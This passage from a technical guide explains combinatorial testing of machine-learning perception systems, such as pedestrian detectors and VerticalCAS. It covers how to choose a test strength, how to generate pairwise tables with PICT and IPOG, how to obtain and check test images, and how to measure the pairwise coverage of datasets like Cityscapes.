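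The failure would still be easy to find by luck. Four or five of the five conditions are present in 6 of the 32 combinations, so six cases drawn at random have a 71% chance of including at least one of them. If darkness alone lowered performance by 8 points instead, darkness and any one other condition would be enough to cause the failure, and a pairwise set would certainly contain the failing pairs. A test set's strength describes what it is guaranteed to contain, but a low-strength set will often contain more complicated failures too.

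A second difference, seen in the street-lamp example, is that a trained model may fail on only some samples of a test case. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 30% of pictures of icy nights. In Bosch's set of 21 cases, 19 of the 20 combinations of time and street condition occur only once. If icy night is one of those 19 and the tester takes one picture for it, the detector has a 70% chance of passing. Raising the strength to 3 would put icy nights into at least three test cases, because each of the three sky conditions must occur with them. The extra cases would help partly by testing triples and partly by testing the same pair again.

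*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example of both the value and the limits of pairs. It describes a simulated car that had to avoid other vehicles and a jaywalking pedestrian using only a camera and an object-detecting neural network. The scene had 16 parameters, including the colours and models of the cars, the pedestrian's clothing and fog. Their values form about 31 billion combinations but only 2,562 pairs, and 47 test cases covered every pair.

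In one of the tests derived from the covering array, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered clear in time. The team then kept the colours, models and fog fixed and changed only the continuous parameters, which were the starting positions of two cars and the pedestrian's walking speed. In a variant close to the original test, the same kind of detection failure led to a rear-end collision. The pairwise test had exposed the weakness without producing a crash, so a team that recorded only collisions would have marked it as passed.

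Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, a covering array followed by a random search came closer to the boundary between a collision and a near miss than random selection alone, and a guided search came closer still. This result supports using pairwise sets as a starting point for further tests. Tuncali and colleagues also suspected that neural detectors might be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties, but they did not measure how many properties must combine to make a detector fail.

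Two studies listed on NIST's page about autonomous systems measured combinatorial tests by the faults they found. For driver-assistance systems, Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022) described the possible driving scenarios in a feature model, which lists the options and the rules for combining them, and selected scenarios that covered the required interactions between options. They then checked which *mutants*, versions of the system with a deliberately planted fault, the scenarios exposed. Selecting scenarios this way greatly reduced the testing effort and still detected about the same share of mutants. In experiments with automated driving by Klück and colleagues (2023), combinatorial tests of strength 3 found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests did not do so in every experiment.

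Both results are more relevant to an ODD than results from a web browser, because their test cases describe traffic situations. They are still weak evidence about trained models, because people chose and inserted the faults, whereas a network's weaknesses come from its training and nobody has a complete list of them to score against. A good mutation score shows that the selected scenarios can expose the planted kinds of fault, but not how many weather and lighting conditions have to coincide before a network overlooks a pedestrian.

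NIST's strongest example for testing combinations of more than two conditions is a fatal crash of a car in automated mode. NIST describes it as a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the height of the truck and its angle to the car. The crash is a reason to worry about more than pairs, but testers can't tell from one crash whether all four factors were necessary. They would have to repeat the situation with one factor changed at a time, for example with a dark truck.

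A tester would need a version of the failure table for trained models, with ODD parameters in place of program inputs, but none of the studies described above provides one. Until a team has such data for its own kind of model, the claim that pairs reveal most failures is a hypothesis, and a safety case should present it as one.

### EASA's requirement and the case for every combination

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine-learning applications sets out the agency's expectations for trained models. Objectives DM-08 and LM-16 are among those that deal with defining and verifying the ODD. The anticipated means of compliance for DM-08 call for coverage of the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", as Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center quote it. This wording doesn't specify how many conditions must be tested in combination, so an applicant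 could in principle argue that pairs are enough. Stefani and colleagues read the requirement more strictly and demand every combination.

An earlier report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2023) was less demanding in practice. It proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. The case study did this for two parameters, the mission pattern and the operating environment, which amounts to checking every pair of their values. The team judged the result by eye.

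Stefani and colleagues make full coverage practical by reducing the number of combinations before the test. They first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, where this is safe, and work out which of the rest depend on each other. They use these dependencies to exclude combinations, and they divide the parameters into ranges. Then they check which of the remaining combinations the data contain. They add a new scenario for every missing combination and repeat the check until coverage reaches 100%.

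They demonstrate this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Five parameters describe an encounter:

| Parameter | Values considered | Ranges in the full table | Ranges in the reduced table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
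| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 options | 9 | 1 |

The full table has 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues fix the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flies level in their scenarios. They also ignore the previous advice because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

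They then exclude altitudes from which the aircraft cannot come dangerously close in the time left. A near mid-air collision here means a vertical separation of less than 100 ft at the closest approach. Since the intruder flies level, the gap can shrink by at most 3,200 ft per minute, or about 53 ft per second. With τ as the time to closest approach, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

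h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min · τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 ft, so an intruder 1,000 ft above needs no test. The limit rises with the time left and reaches 1,500 ft, the edge of the ODD, at about 26 seconds. When at least that much time is left, every altitude in the ODD needs testing. If the intruder could also climb or descend at full speed, the gap could close twice as fast, and the limit would reach 1,500 ft at about 13 seconds.

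Another exclusion removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. This rule removes about half of the 192,000 combinations, and the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest, which leaves 76,416, a reduction of 60.2%.

The existing data covered 2,001 of these 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%, even though the team had about 1.97 million rows from earlier work. The rows fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations possible before exclusions, and the exclusions removed more than two-thirds of those 6,455. Nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage.

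Within its table, the method has a clear advantage over pairwise testing because it tests every combination of the three remaining parameters, however many of them a failure depends on. But most of the reduction in cases comes from fixing the other two parameters, which cuts the table by 99.7% before either exclusion applies. A pairwise set for all five parameters would need at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 cases before exclusions. It would miss many triples that the exhaustive set contains, but it would include climbing intruders and all nine kinds of previous advice, which the exhaustive set leaves out.

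The rule about aircraft moving apart also deserves scrutiny because the tested system influences what the pilot does next. Suppose the pilot is 300 ft below the intruder and descending, with 20 seconds left. If the network wrongly advised a climb, it could make a harmless encounter dangerous, and the reduced table has no test for this. The altitude limit is safer in this respect because it assumes the fastest possible approach within the scenario.

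Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one data point is enough to cover a combination and that improbable combinations count as much as common ones, just as in a pairwise set. The method also applies only to parameters that are continuous or have a natural order, so the pedestrian model's choice between walking, jogging and cycling would need separate treatment.

### Choosing a strength in practice

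Testing every combination is realistic when there are few parameters and a simulator can easily produce the cases. VerticalCAS meets both conditions because its inputs are a few numbers and a program can generate the 74,415 missing encounters. Bosch's model of roads and lanes has about 1.8 trillion combinations, and a 60% reduction would still leave too many to test. For a camera with a domain of that size, the practical options are testing pairs, triples and perhaps four-way combinations.

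If a simulator renders the images, triples are a sensible default for a model as small as the pedestrian one, where covering them takes 73 cases, compared with 21 for pairs. If drivers have to collect each situation on the road, a team may only manage to cover pairs. It can still require every combination of a few parameters that experts suspect of acting together. For example, requiring all combinations of time of day, street condition and rain takes at least 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 cases, which can also cover many of the pairs of the other parameters.

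A team can also test whether pairs are enough for its own model by running a pairwise set and a 3-way set in simulation, with enough samples per case to tell a real weakness from a chance failure. If the 3-way set reveals failures that no pair of conditions explains, pairs are not enough. If it reveals none, the team has some evidence that pairs are enough, although failures caused by a combination of four conditions may remain.

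For conventional software, Kuhn and colleagues suggested testing one condition beyond what past failures required. If a long record for similar systems shows no failure that needs more than four conditions, testers would cover combinations of up to five. Such a record is harder to build for a trained model, because retraining can remove old weaknesses and create new ones. The comparison between pairs and triples is therefore worth repeating after every major retraining, and it takes little extra work once the simulated scenes exist.

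## Generating the test cases and obtaining the data

A team that has decided to test pairs of conditions needs a table of test cases, and then images that match those cases. Software normally produces the table, but a tester can build a small one by hand.

A pedestrian detector might have an ODD with four parameters of three values each: weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), road layout (straight, bend, junction) and distance to the pedestrian (near, medium, far). This domain has 81 combinations and 54 pairs of values, the same as Cohen and colleagues' telephone call example. Each test case contains six pairs, so covering all 54 takes at least nine cases.

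Nine test cases are also enough. If each parameter's values are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the order given, with *a* as the weather and *b* as the light, each of the nine combinations of *a* and *b* gives one test case. Its road layout is a + b and its distance is a + 2b, both modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3).

| Case | a | b | a + b | a + 2b | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | clear, day, straight, near |
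| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | clear, dusk, bend, far |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | clear, night, junction, medium |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rain, day, bend, medium |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | rain, dusk, junction, near |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | rain, night, straight, far |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | fog, day, junction, far |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fog, dusk, straight, medium |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | fog, night, bend, near |

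The case with a distant pedestrian at a bend satisfies a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 1, so a = 0, which is case 2. The case with rain and a distant pedestrian satisfies a = 1 and a + 2b = 2, so b = 2, which is case 6. Any two of the four columns determine a and b, so every pair of conditions occurs exactly once.

Nine cases cannot cover every pair if there is a fifth parameter with three values. If they did, each pair would again occur exactly once, so each value would occur in three cases and no two cases would share more than one value. Case 1 would then share each of its five values with two other cases, and these would all be different because none could share two values with Case 1. That requires ten other cases, but there are only eight. Real ODDs have more parameters, unequal numbers of values and exclusions, so testers need a more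 general method.

### Repairing the table after an exclusion

Suppose the manufacturer now excludes fog at night. Only case 9 contains that pair, but deleting the case would also remove the only test of five allowed pairs: fog at a bend, fog with a near pedestrian, night at a bend, night with a near pedestrian, and a near pedestrian at a bend. The other eight cases cover 48 of the 53 allowed pairs, or 91%.

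Two new cases restore the five pairs:

| Case | Situation | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | fog, day, bend, near | fog + bend, fog + near, bend + near |
| 11 | clear, night, bend, near | night + bend, night + near |

A single case could not do this, because it would have to contain both fog and night. The repaired table has ten cases, and no smaller table can cover the 53 pairs. Fog needs three cases, one for each road layout, and night needs another three. None of these six can have clear or rainy weather by day or at dusk, so those four combinations need four more cases.

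The manual of PICT, Microsoft's generator, warns against deleting forbidden cases for the same reason. According to the copy kept by Nantes Université, *Pairwise Independent Combinatorial Testing tool*, it is better to state the exclusion before generating the table. The input for the example is a short text file:

```
Weather:  clear, rain, fog
Light:    day, dusk, night
Layout:   straight, bend, junction
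Distance: near, medium, far

IF [Weather] = "fog" THEN [Light] <> "night";
```

### Building one case at a time

Czerwonka (2006), in *Pairwise Testing in Real World*, explains how PICT works. The tool first makes a list for every two parameters, with one entry for each combination of their values. It marks each entry as uncovered, covered or excluded. The example has six lists of nine entries, and one entry, fog at night, starts as excluded. PICT then builds the cases as follows:

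1. Find the list with the most uncovered entries and take its first uncovered combination. This fixes two values of the new case.
2. Look at uncovered combinations that agree with the values chosen so far and fill at least one open parameter. Take the one that adds the most new pairs without creating an excluded combination.
3. Repeat step 2 until every parameter has a value. If no uncovered combination fits, fill the gap with an allowed combination that is already covered.
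4. Mark the pairs in the finished case as covered and start the next case. Stop when no uncovered entry remains.

Computer scientists call such a method *greedy*, because it always takes the largest immediate gain. Following these steps by hand, and settling ties by the order of the lists, gives these first six cases:

| Case | Weather | Light | Layout | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | straight | near |
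| 2 | clear | dusk | bend | medium |
| 3 | clear | night | junction | far |
| 4 | rain | dusk | straight | far |
| 5 | rain | night | bend | near |
| 6 | rain | day | junction | medium |

No pair occurs twice, so these cases cover 36 pairs and leave 17. The seventh case starts with fog on a straight road. Fog at night is excluded, so the case can't be completed with night and a medium distance, which would have added six new pairs. The best allowed completions add four new pairs, and one such completion gives the case fog, day, straight and far. Choosing it leaves 13 pairs, which need at least four more cases, for a total of at least eleven.

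Ten cases were still possible after the sixth. Starting the seventh with fog at a bend would have led to the case of fog, day, bend and far, which adds six new pairs. The greedy method makes each choice without considering later ones, so it can start with fog on a straight road even though that is a worse choice.

PICT converts every exclusion rule into excluded combinations before it builds the first case. It also finds pairs that no single rule excludes but several rules together do, such as rain without reflection in the earlier Bosch example. Some rules exclude a combination of three conditions, such as fog, dusk and a distant pedestrian, but allow each pair among them. For these rules, PICT adds a list of triples for the three parameters, marks the forbidden triple as excluded and treats the others as already covered, so it does not have to cover them.

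Users can also weight values, for example to prefer clear weather, but PICT uses the weights only to choose between options that would cover equally many new pairs. Giving clear weather a weight of 10 therefore does not make it ten times as common in the table, and weights cannot turn a pairwise set into a sample of the operating distribution.

PICT can also generate the separate tests for conditions outside the ODD. Users mark the out-of-ODD values as invalid, and PICT puts at most one of them in each test case. If a case contained both heavy snow and a speed above the vehicle's limit, an alarm triggered by the snow could hide a failure to detect the speed.

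### Adding one parameter at a time

Lei, Kacker and colleagues (2007) generalised an existing pairwise method that adds parameters one by one in *IPOG*. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) describes the resulting algorithm, which the test generator ACTS uses. For pairs, IPOG starts with all combinations of the two parameters that have the most values. It then adds each remaining parameter in two steps. *Horizontal growth* gives the new parameter a value in every existing case, and *vertical growth* then adds cases for any pairs still missing.

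In the example, IPOG can start with the eight allowed combinations of weather and light. Adding the road layout creates 18 new pairs, nine with weather and nine with light. Each of the eight cases can cover two new pairs, so horizontal growth covers at most 16. If it assigns the layouts as in the original table, the missing pairs are fog at a bend and night at a bend. Vertical growth adds a case for each, leaving the light unspecified in the fog case and the weather unspecified in the night case.

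Adding the distance creates 27 new pairs. The first eight cases can cover 24 of them, and the other three pair a near pedestrian with fog, with night and with a bend. Setting the distance to near in both added cases covers these three. The values still open can be anything the exclusion allows. The result has ten cases, the smallest possible number.

The way IPOG breaks ties can affect how many pairs are still missing after horizontal growth. When it assigns a layout to rain at dusk, a straight road and a junction each add two new pairs. The ten-case table comes from choosing the junction, which leaves two pairs missing after horizontal growth. The straight road would have left four.

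According to work summarised by NIST, vertical growth is optimal for pairs (strength 2) but not at higher strengths, so any unnecessary test cases in a pairwise set come from horizontal growth. For higher strengths, Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, changed the order in which the algorithm covers the missing combinations. For many real systems, this produced fewer test cases than an arbitrary order.

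Exclusions are harder to handle when a case is incomplete. Suppose the generator has chosen rain and no reflection but has not yet chosen a street condition. The case does not yet break the rule that rain wets the road or the rule that wet roads reflect, but no street condition would satisfy both. The generator therefore has to check whether the case can still be completed each time it chooses a value. It can use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of rules, or a binary decision diagram, which represents all allowed cases compactly so that the generator can look up the answer.

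### How close the result is to the smallest table

Finding the smallest pairwise table is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large model. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) notes that even one step of the greedy approach, finding the case that covers the most new combinations, is NP-hard, and that finding that case every time would still not guarantee the smallest table.

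Czerwonka compared the sizes of the tables from eight generators in 2006. Some of his results are:

| Model | Smallest table | PICT | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters with 3 values | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 13 parameters with 3 values | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 parameters with 2 values | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 parameters with 10 values | 180 | 210 | 231 |

The first row is the pedestrian example without its exclusion. No generator in the comparison was best on every model.

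PICT produces the same table every time unless the user asks it to randomise its choices. According to the version of the manual kept by Nantes Université, the number of cases commonly differs by 5–10% between random seeds. A team can therefore run the tool many times, keep the smallest table and record the seed that produced it. This takes little time if PICT generates each table in under a second.

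Exact methods use a solver to check whether a table with a given number of cases exists. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) reports that this can prove a table is the smallest possible, but that it usually becomes impractical for large models and often takes many runs. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) uses integer programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. It starts with the size of the smallest table for the model without exclusions. If no table of that size fits the exclusions, it increases the number of cases until one does. If one fits, it tries smaller numbers until none does. In the pedestrian example, it would find no table with nine cases but would find one with ten.

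Reducing the number of cases is worth the effort when each case is expensive. If a team records 100 photographs per case, going from 210 cases to 200 saves 1,000 photographs. In simulation the saving may be trivial, and the extra cases make the test more thorough.

### Growing the table from earlier cases

Bosch's road experiment used PICT on a much larger model. Testers combined seven parameters for the road, such as its type, shape and elevation, with eight for its lanes, such as their width and markings. They used the results to generate road networks for a driving simulator.

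| Model | Parameters | Combinations | Pairs | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
| Lanes | 8 | 6.8 million | 1,789 | 210 |
| Road and lanes | 15 | 1.8 trillion | 6,604 | 420 |
| Road, lanes and friction | 16 | 7.4 trillion | 7,088 | 420 |

Gladisch and colleagues report that PICT took less than a second for each model. The combined model contains 6,604 − 1,185 − 1,789 = 3,630 pairs that combine a road value with a lane value, more than half of the total. Testing the two smaller tables separately would not guarantee that any of these pairs are covered.

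The last row describes a table built from scratch. The testers also gave PICT the first 420 cases as seeds. Those cases all had normal friction, so they covered no pairs that included the other three friction values, and PICT needed 63 new cases to cover those pairs.

The numbers 420 and 63 would make sense if the two largest parameters had 21 and 20 values. Covering every pair of those values takes 21 × 20 = 420 cases, and combining three new friction values with each of 21 values takes 63. A well-chosen set of 63 cases covers all the new pairs, but 200 cases with randomly chosen friction values might miss some.

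When the testers instead filled in the friction at random in the old cases, PICT added no cases in nine of ten trials and one case, for a single missing pair, in the tenth. A road value that occurs in 20 old cases has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of never occurring with very low friction.

This is a good reason to vary conditions that are not yet in the table. A simulation team can randomise friction, vegetation or the colours of parked cars from the start and store the settings with each image. If one of these later becomes a parameter, the old data may already cover most of its pairs. This helps less with recordings, because most of the roads may have been dry and values that were not recorded may be impossible to recover.

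Seeds also saved work on Bosch's model of a crossing pedestrian. Eight scenarios from an earlier study already covered 175 of the model's 321 pairs. PICT added 15 cases to cover the rest, for a total of 23. Starting from scratch would have taken 21 cases, so reusing the scenarios made the table two cases longer but left six fewer to produce.

PICT's rules for seeds suit planned tests better than finished images. If a seed contains a value that is no longer in the PICT model, PICT chooses a new value to replace it and keeps the rest of the case. For example, if a team splits "night" into lit and unlit night, PICT may change an old seed's "night" to "day", even though its photographs show darkness. PICT would then count pairs that the data do not contain, so the team has to relabel the old images before using them as seeds. It should also check for old cases that break a new exclusion, because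 PICT skips those entirely.

### Choosing a source of images

The table describes situations, and a team still has to obtain samples of them. Gladisch and colleagues suggest synthesising the data or giving the test cases to recording crews as instructions. An archive of earlier recordings may also contain suitable images. The main options differ in cost, control and realism:

| Source | Cost | Control | Realism |
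|---|---|---|---|
| Search in existing data | low if good labels exist | limited to what somebody recorded | real sensors and unstaged scenes |
| Targeted recording | high, especially for rare weather | good for people and places, poor for weather | real sensors, but often staged scenes |
| Simulation | high for building scenes, low for each further image | very good | depends on the scenes and sensor models |
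| Image generation | low for each image, plus checking | uncertain, especially for distance and geometry | can look convincing but not match the real camera |

It usually makes sense to search existing data first, because any cases found there can be used as seeds. Requiring each image to match a complete test case is too strict, because an archive may contain no image that matches all ten values of a Bosch test case, yet cover most of its 45 pairs in different images. The team can label the images it has, give the resulting cases to PICT as seeds, and find other sources only for the cases PICT adds.

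The team must not use the detector under test to select the test images. If it searches for pedestrians in fog by running that detector over the archive, it will find the pedestrians the detector recognises and leave out those it misses. Using human labels or a different sensor, such as lidar, avoids this bias. The team also has to exclude drives used for training, including neighbouring frames that were not themselves used. Even 200 matching frames may be too little data, because at ten frames per second they may come from a single 20-second encounter.

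Targeted recording suits situations that are missing from the archive and safe to stage. A crew can choose the junction and tell an actor where to stand, but it has to wait for the weather. Because of this wait, the table with the fewest cases is not necessarily the most efficient. The ten-case example needs all eight allowed combinations of weather and light, so it needs at least eight sessions. On a rainy night, a crew can record a pedestrian at three distances on each of three road layouts if the layouts are close together. Doing this in every session would cover all 8 × 9 = 72 allowed combinations. The extra recordings would take far less time than waiting for fog again.

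PICT can group parameters that are expensive to change and combine them first, which can reduce the number of configurations needed. In Czerwonka's software testing example, 31 test cases needed 17 hardware configurations. Grouping the hardware parameters increased the number of test cases to 54 but reduced the configurations to nine. Recording teams could group weather and light in the same way. Czerwonka warns that grouping can lose some of the combinations a user expects, so the team should recount the coverage of the finished table.

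Simulation is the obvious choice for situations that would endanger people, such as a child running in front of a car. Inflatable or other destructible targets can replace people and vehicles on a test track, but a detector may not respond to them as it would to the real thing. A simulator can also change one condition and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible outdoors.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a simulated scene with a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers, in which the network detected both. With the car and trousers both white, it missed the car. With a different model of car, still in white, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. The positions were the same throughout, so the colours and the model of the car must have caused the differences.

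Such a result may still depend on the simulator. Its developers argue that advanced 3D models and rendering tools from computer games can minimise the gap between virtual tests and the real world. This is plausible for the shape of a car, but harder to assume for fog, wet roads or headlight glare on a camera lens. The best check is to reproduce some simulated cases with a real camera and compare the detector's failure rates. These should include cases the detector passes in simulation, because an unrealistically easy scene can hide a weakness.

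Image generators can produce varied images without a 3D model of every scene. Bosch's PromptAttack, for example, generates images from text. Another approach edits existing photographs, but darkening a daytime photograph may not produce a good picture of night, because headlights, street lamps and sensor noise change the image in ways that lower brightness alone does not reproduce. Generated images are therefore useful for finding possible weaknesses in the model, but claims about its performance with the real camera need further evidence.

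The images for a table often come from several sources, which can make the results hard to interpret. If all the fog images are simulated and all the clear ones are recorded, a higher miss rate in fog may come from the fog or the simulator. One remedy is to treat the source as another parameter. In the ten-case table, a team could record cases 4, 6, 7, 8 and 11 and simulate the others. Every weather, light, layout and distance would then occur in both kinds of image, with no extra test cases.

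### Checking what the images show

An image may not show the conditions its test case requires. The rain may stop before the crew starts recording, or an image generator may put a "distant" pedestrian in the foreground. In the nine-case table each pair occurs only once, so if a case has no valid image, its six pairs go untested.

Each value needs a definition that somebody can check. "Fog" could mean visibility below a stated number of metres, "night" illuminance below a stated limit, and "near" a pedestrian less than 20 metres away. The evidence that an image meets these definitions depends on its source. Recording crews can measure illuminance and distance, and a simulator can export its settings. For archive images, timestamps and locations help establish the light and the road layout, but a weather station several kilometres away is weak evidence of fog at the camera.

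A pedestrian can be in a simulated scene but hidden behind a van, so the simulator settings alone don't establish that a sensor can see the pedestrian. The framework in *Requirements-driven Test Generation* therefore models whether each object is physically visible to each sensor. One of its requirements counts a failure only when an object stays visible but undetected for longer than a set time. Teams that test single images can apply the same idea by checking that enough of the pedestrian is visible. The required amount should come from the ODD and the safety requirements, not from what the detector recognises.

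The number of pixels a pedestrian occupies can be used to check the distance label on a generated image. This number falls with the square of the distance, so someone who fills 20,000 pixels at 10 metres should fill about 1,250 at 40 metres with the same camera. If an image labelled "far" shows a pedestrian of 15,000 pixels, the label is wrong. Because adults and children differ in size, this check catches only large errors.

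Two people can independently label conditions that cannot be measured from the image, such as whether a road looks wet. They do this without seeing the intended test case, because people who know that an image is supposed to show rain may be too willing to see it. Frequent disagreement between the two suggests that the value needs a better definition.

An image that fails the check can often stay in the dataset under its correct label. If the rain had stopped but the road was still wet, the photograph may cover a pair that another test case was meant to supply. The team then has to recalculate coverage from the corrected labels and use the generator to produce test cases for any pairs still missing.

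## Measuring the pairwise coverage of an existing dataset

A team often has thousands of recordings before anyone writes down a table of parameters. It can measure how much of the table those recordings cover in five steps:

1. Label every image with one value for each parameter.
2. List the pairs of values in each image. With ten parameters, each image contains 45 pairs.
3. Collect the different pairs in the whole dataset and count those that the ODD allows.
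4. Divide this count by the number of all allowed pairs.
5. Look through the missing pairs and find out why each one is missing.

Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example small enough to check by eye:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
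| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three parameters with two values each have 12 pairs, and the four animals cover ten of them, or 83%. The missing pairs are hair without live birth and ocean without live birth. Both are possible, since echidnas have hair and lay eggs, and sea turtles live in the ocean and lay eggs. No animal with hair both lives in the ocean and lays eggs, so filling the two gaps takes two more animals.

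The third step matters when an archive contains images from outside the ODD. In the previous section, excluding fog at night reduced the coverage of the nine-case pedestrian table to 91%. Dividing all 54 of the table's pairs by the 53 allowed pairs would give an impossible 102%. Removing only the forbidden pair from the count would give 100%, which is still too high because the entire foggy-night image is outside the ODD and none of its pairs should count.

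If nobody can tell which value of a condition an image shows, it is best to leave that label blank. An image with nine known values out of ten still contributes 36 pairs. Filling the blank with "dry" because most roads are dry could count pairs as covered when no image shows them.

### How wrong labels and impossible pairs distort the score

A pair counts as covered if one image is labelled with both conditions, so one wrong label can hide a gap. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 night images, none of them on an icy road, and labellers mistake another road surface for ice once in 1,000 images. About ten images would then be wrongly labelled as icy, and the chance of there being none is less than 1 in 20,000. With only 100 night images, that chance would be about 90%. A missing pair is therefore more likely to be counted as covered in a larger archive.

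The opposite mistake has less effect. If three images really show icy nights and each has a 10% chance of a wrong label, the pair disappears from the count only one time in 1,000. Random labelling errors therefore tend to raise the score. Systematic errors can lower it, for example if the labelling software never detects ice.

A practical check is to sort the pairs by how many images contain them and look at the images of the rarest pairs. Bosch's pedestrian model has 321 pairs, so checking up to three images per pair means looking at no more than 963, however large the archive is.

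Impossible pairs lower the score unless they are excluded. If the Bosch testers had forgotten their rule about reflections, a dataset with all 321 allowed pairs would have scored 321/323, or 99.4%. A label that can take only one of its values lowers the score far more, because its other values form impossible pairs with every other parameter.

### Cityscapes and the Audi dataset

Gladisch and colleagues measured the pairwise coverage of two public driving datasets, Cityscapes and one from Audi. Neither dataset described the driving conditions in enough detail, so the researchers used segmentation maps, which assign each pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. They turned each class into a yes/no parameter, set to "yes" if the class filled at least 50 pixels.

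| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training data | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation data | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| Audi | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Validation data are images that developers hold back from training to check a model during development. The 34 Cityscapes classes form 561 pairs of classes, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 2,244 combinations.

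About 229 pairs are missing from the Cityscapes training data, and most of them say nothing about driving. Three labels have the same value in every image. The recording car itself and the area outside the region of interest are always present, and the label for licence plates never is. A constant label can form only two of the four possible pairs with a label that varies, and two constant labels can form only one. The three labels therefore account for

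3 × 31 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 195

missing pairs. Without these labels, 1,860 pairs would remain, and the training images would cover about 98% of them. Filling the 195 gaps would mean taking pictures in which the recording car is invisible, or labelling licence plates that are presumably already in the pictures.

The validation images also contain no tunnels, so the tunnel label is constant too. This is a real gap, because we cannot use these images to test how a model performs when a tunnel is in view. If we remove only the three uninformative labels and keep the tunnel label, validation coverage is about 90%.

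In the Audi data, every label varies. Of the 703 combinations of two classes, 602 have all four pairs of values and 101 lack one. Gladisch and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the larger number of images. But without its constant labels, the Cityscapes training set would score higher than Audi's, even though it has fewer than a quarter as many images. Because the two datasets have different lists of classes, neither comparison shows which is more varied.

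The presence of object classes is also a rough stand-in for an ODD. None of the Cityscapes classes describes weather or time of day, so a dataset recorded entirely on dry days could score just as well. The 50-pixel threshold is so low that "person present" can mean someone barely visible, since a pedestrian who fills 20,000 pixels at 10 metres would still fill 50 at 200 metres. A driving camera also hardly needs to handle some of the required pairs, such as a bus in a picture without a road. PICT processed the Audi data in under ten seconds, so the calculation works on thousands of images, but the analysis does not measure how well either dataset covers driving conditions.

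### Requiring several samples per pair

The weighted measure of Cheng and colleagues can require more than one sample for a pair. Experts give every value a whole-number weight, and the product of two weights is the number of samples that pair requires. The measure can also use the sum of the weights or the larger of the two. Samples beyond the requirement do not count:

weighted coverage = Σ min(nₚ, rₚ) / Σ rₚ, over all allowed pairs p

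where nₚ is the number of samples containing pair p and rₚ is the number required. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary pairwise coverage.

Take the pedestrian example with time of day, weather and clothing, and give night a weight of 3, rain a weight of 2 and all other values a weight of 1. Suppose an archive has 20 photographs of a dry day with light clothing, five of a rainy day with dark clothing, four of a dry night with dark clothing and two of a rainy night with light clothing. All twelve pairs occur, so ordinary coverage is 100%. The pairs of time and weather look like this:

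| Pair | Required | Photographs | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| day + dry | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| day + rain | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| night + dry | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| night + rain | 6 | 2 | 2 |

These pairs contribute 8 of the 12 required samples. Time and clothing contribute 7 of 8, because night with light clothing has two photographs and needs three. Weather and clothing contribute all 6. The weighted coverage is therefore 21/26, or 81%. Four more photographs of rainy nights, at least one of them with light clothing, would raise it to 100%, but another thousand photographs of dry days would not change it.

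Weights on single values can't raise the requirement for only one pair. If an icy night needs six samples, "icy" or "night" must have a weight above 1, which also raises the requirement for its other pairs. A team worried only about icy nights can set the required number for each pair directly and use the same formula. It should also count frames from one encounter as a single sample. A pair that reaches the minimum has enough data to be worth examining, but the team needs a separate calculation to find how many samples would support a claim about the model's performance.

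When the domain has exclusions, software must check which pairs of values can occur in at least one allowed test case. Twenty parameters with three values each form 190 pairs of parameters, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so this takes at most 190 × 9 = 1,710 checks. For triples, it takes at most 1,140 × 27 = 30,780. Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 for triples, which is 1,140 × 9, so they seem to have used the nine combinations of a pair instead of the 27 of a triple.

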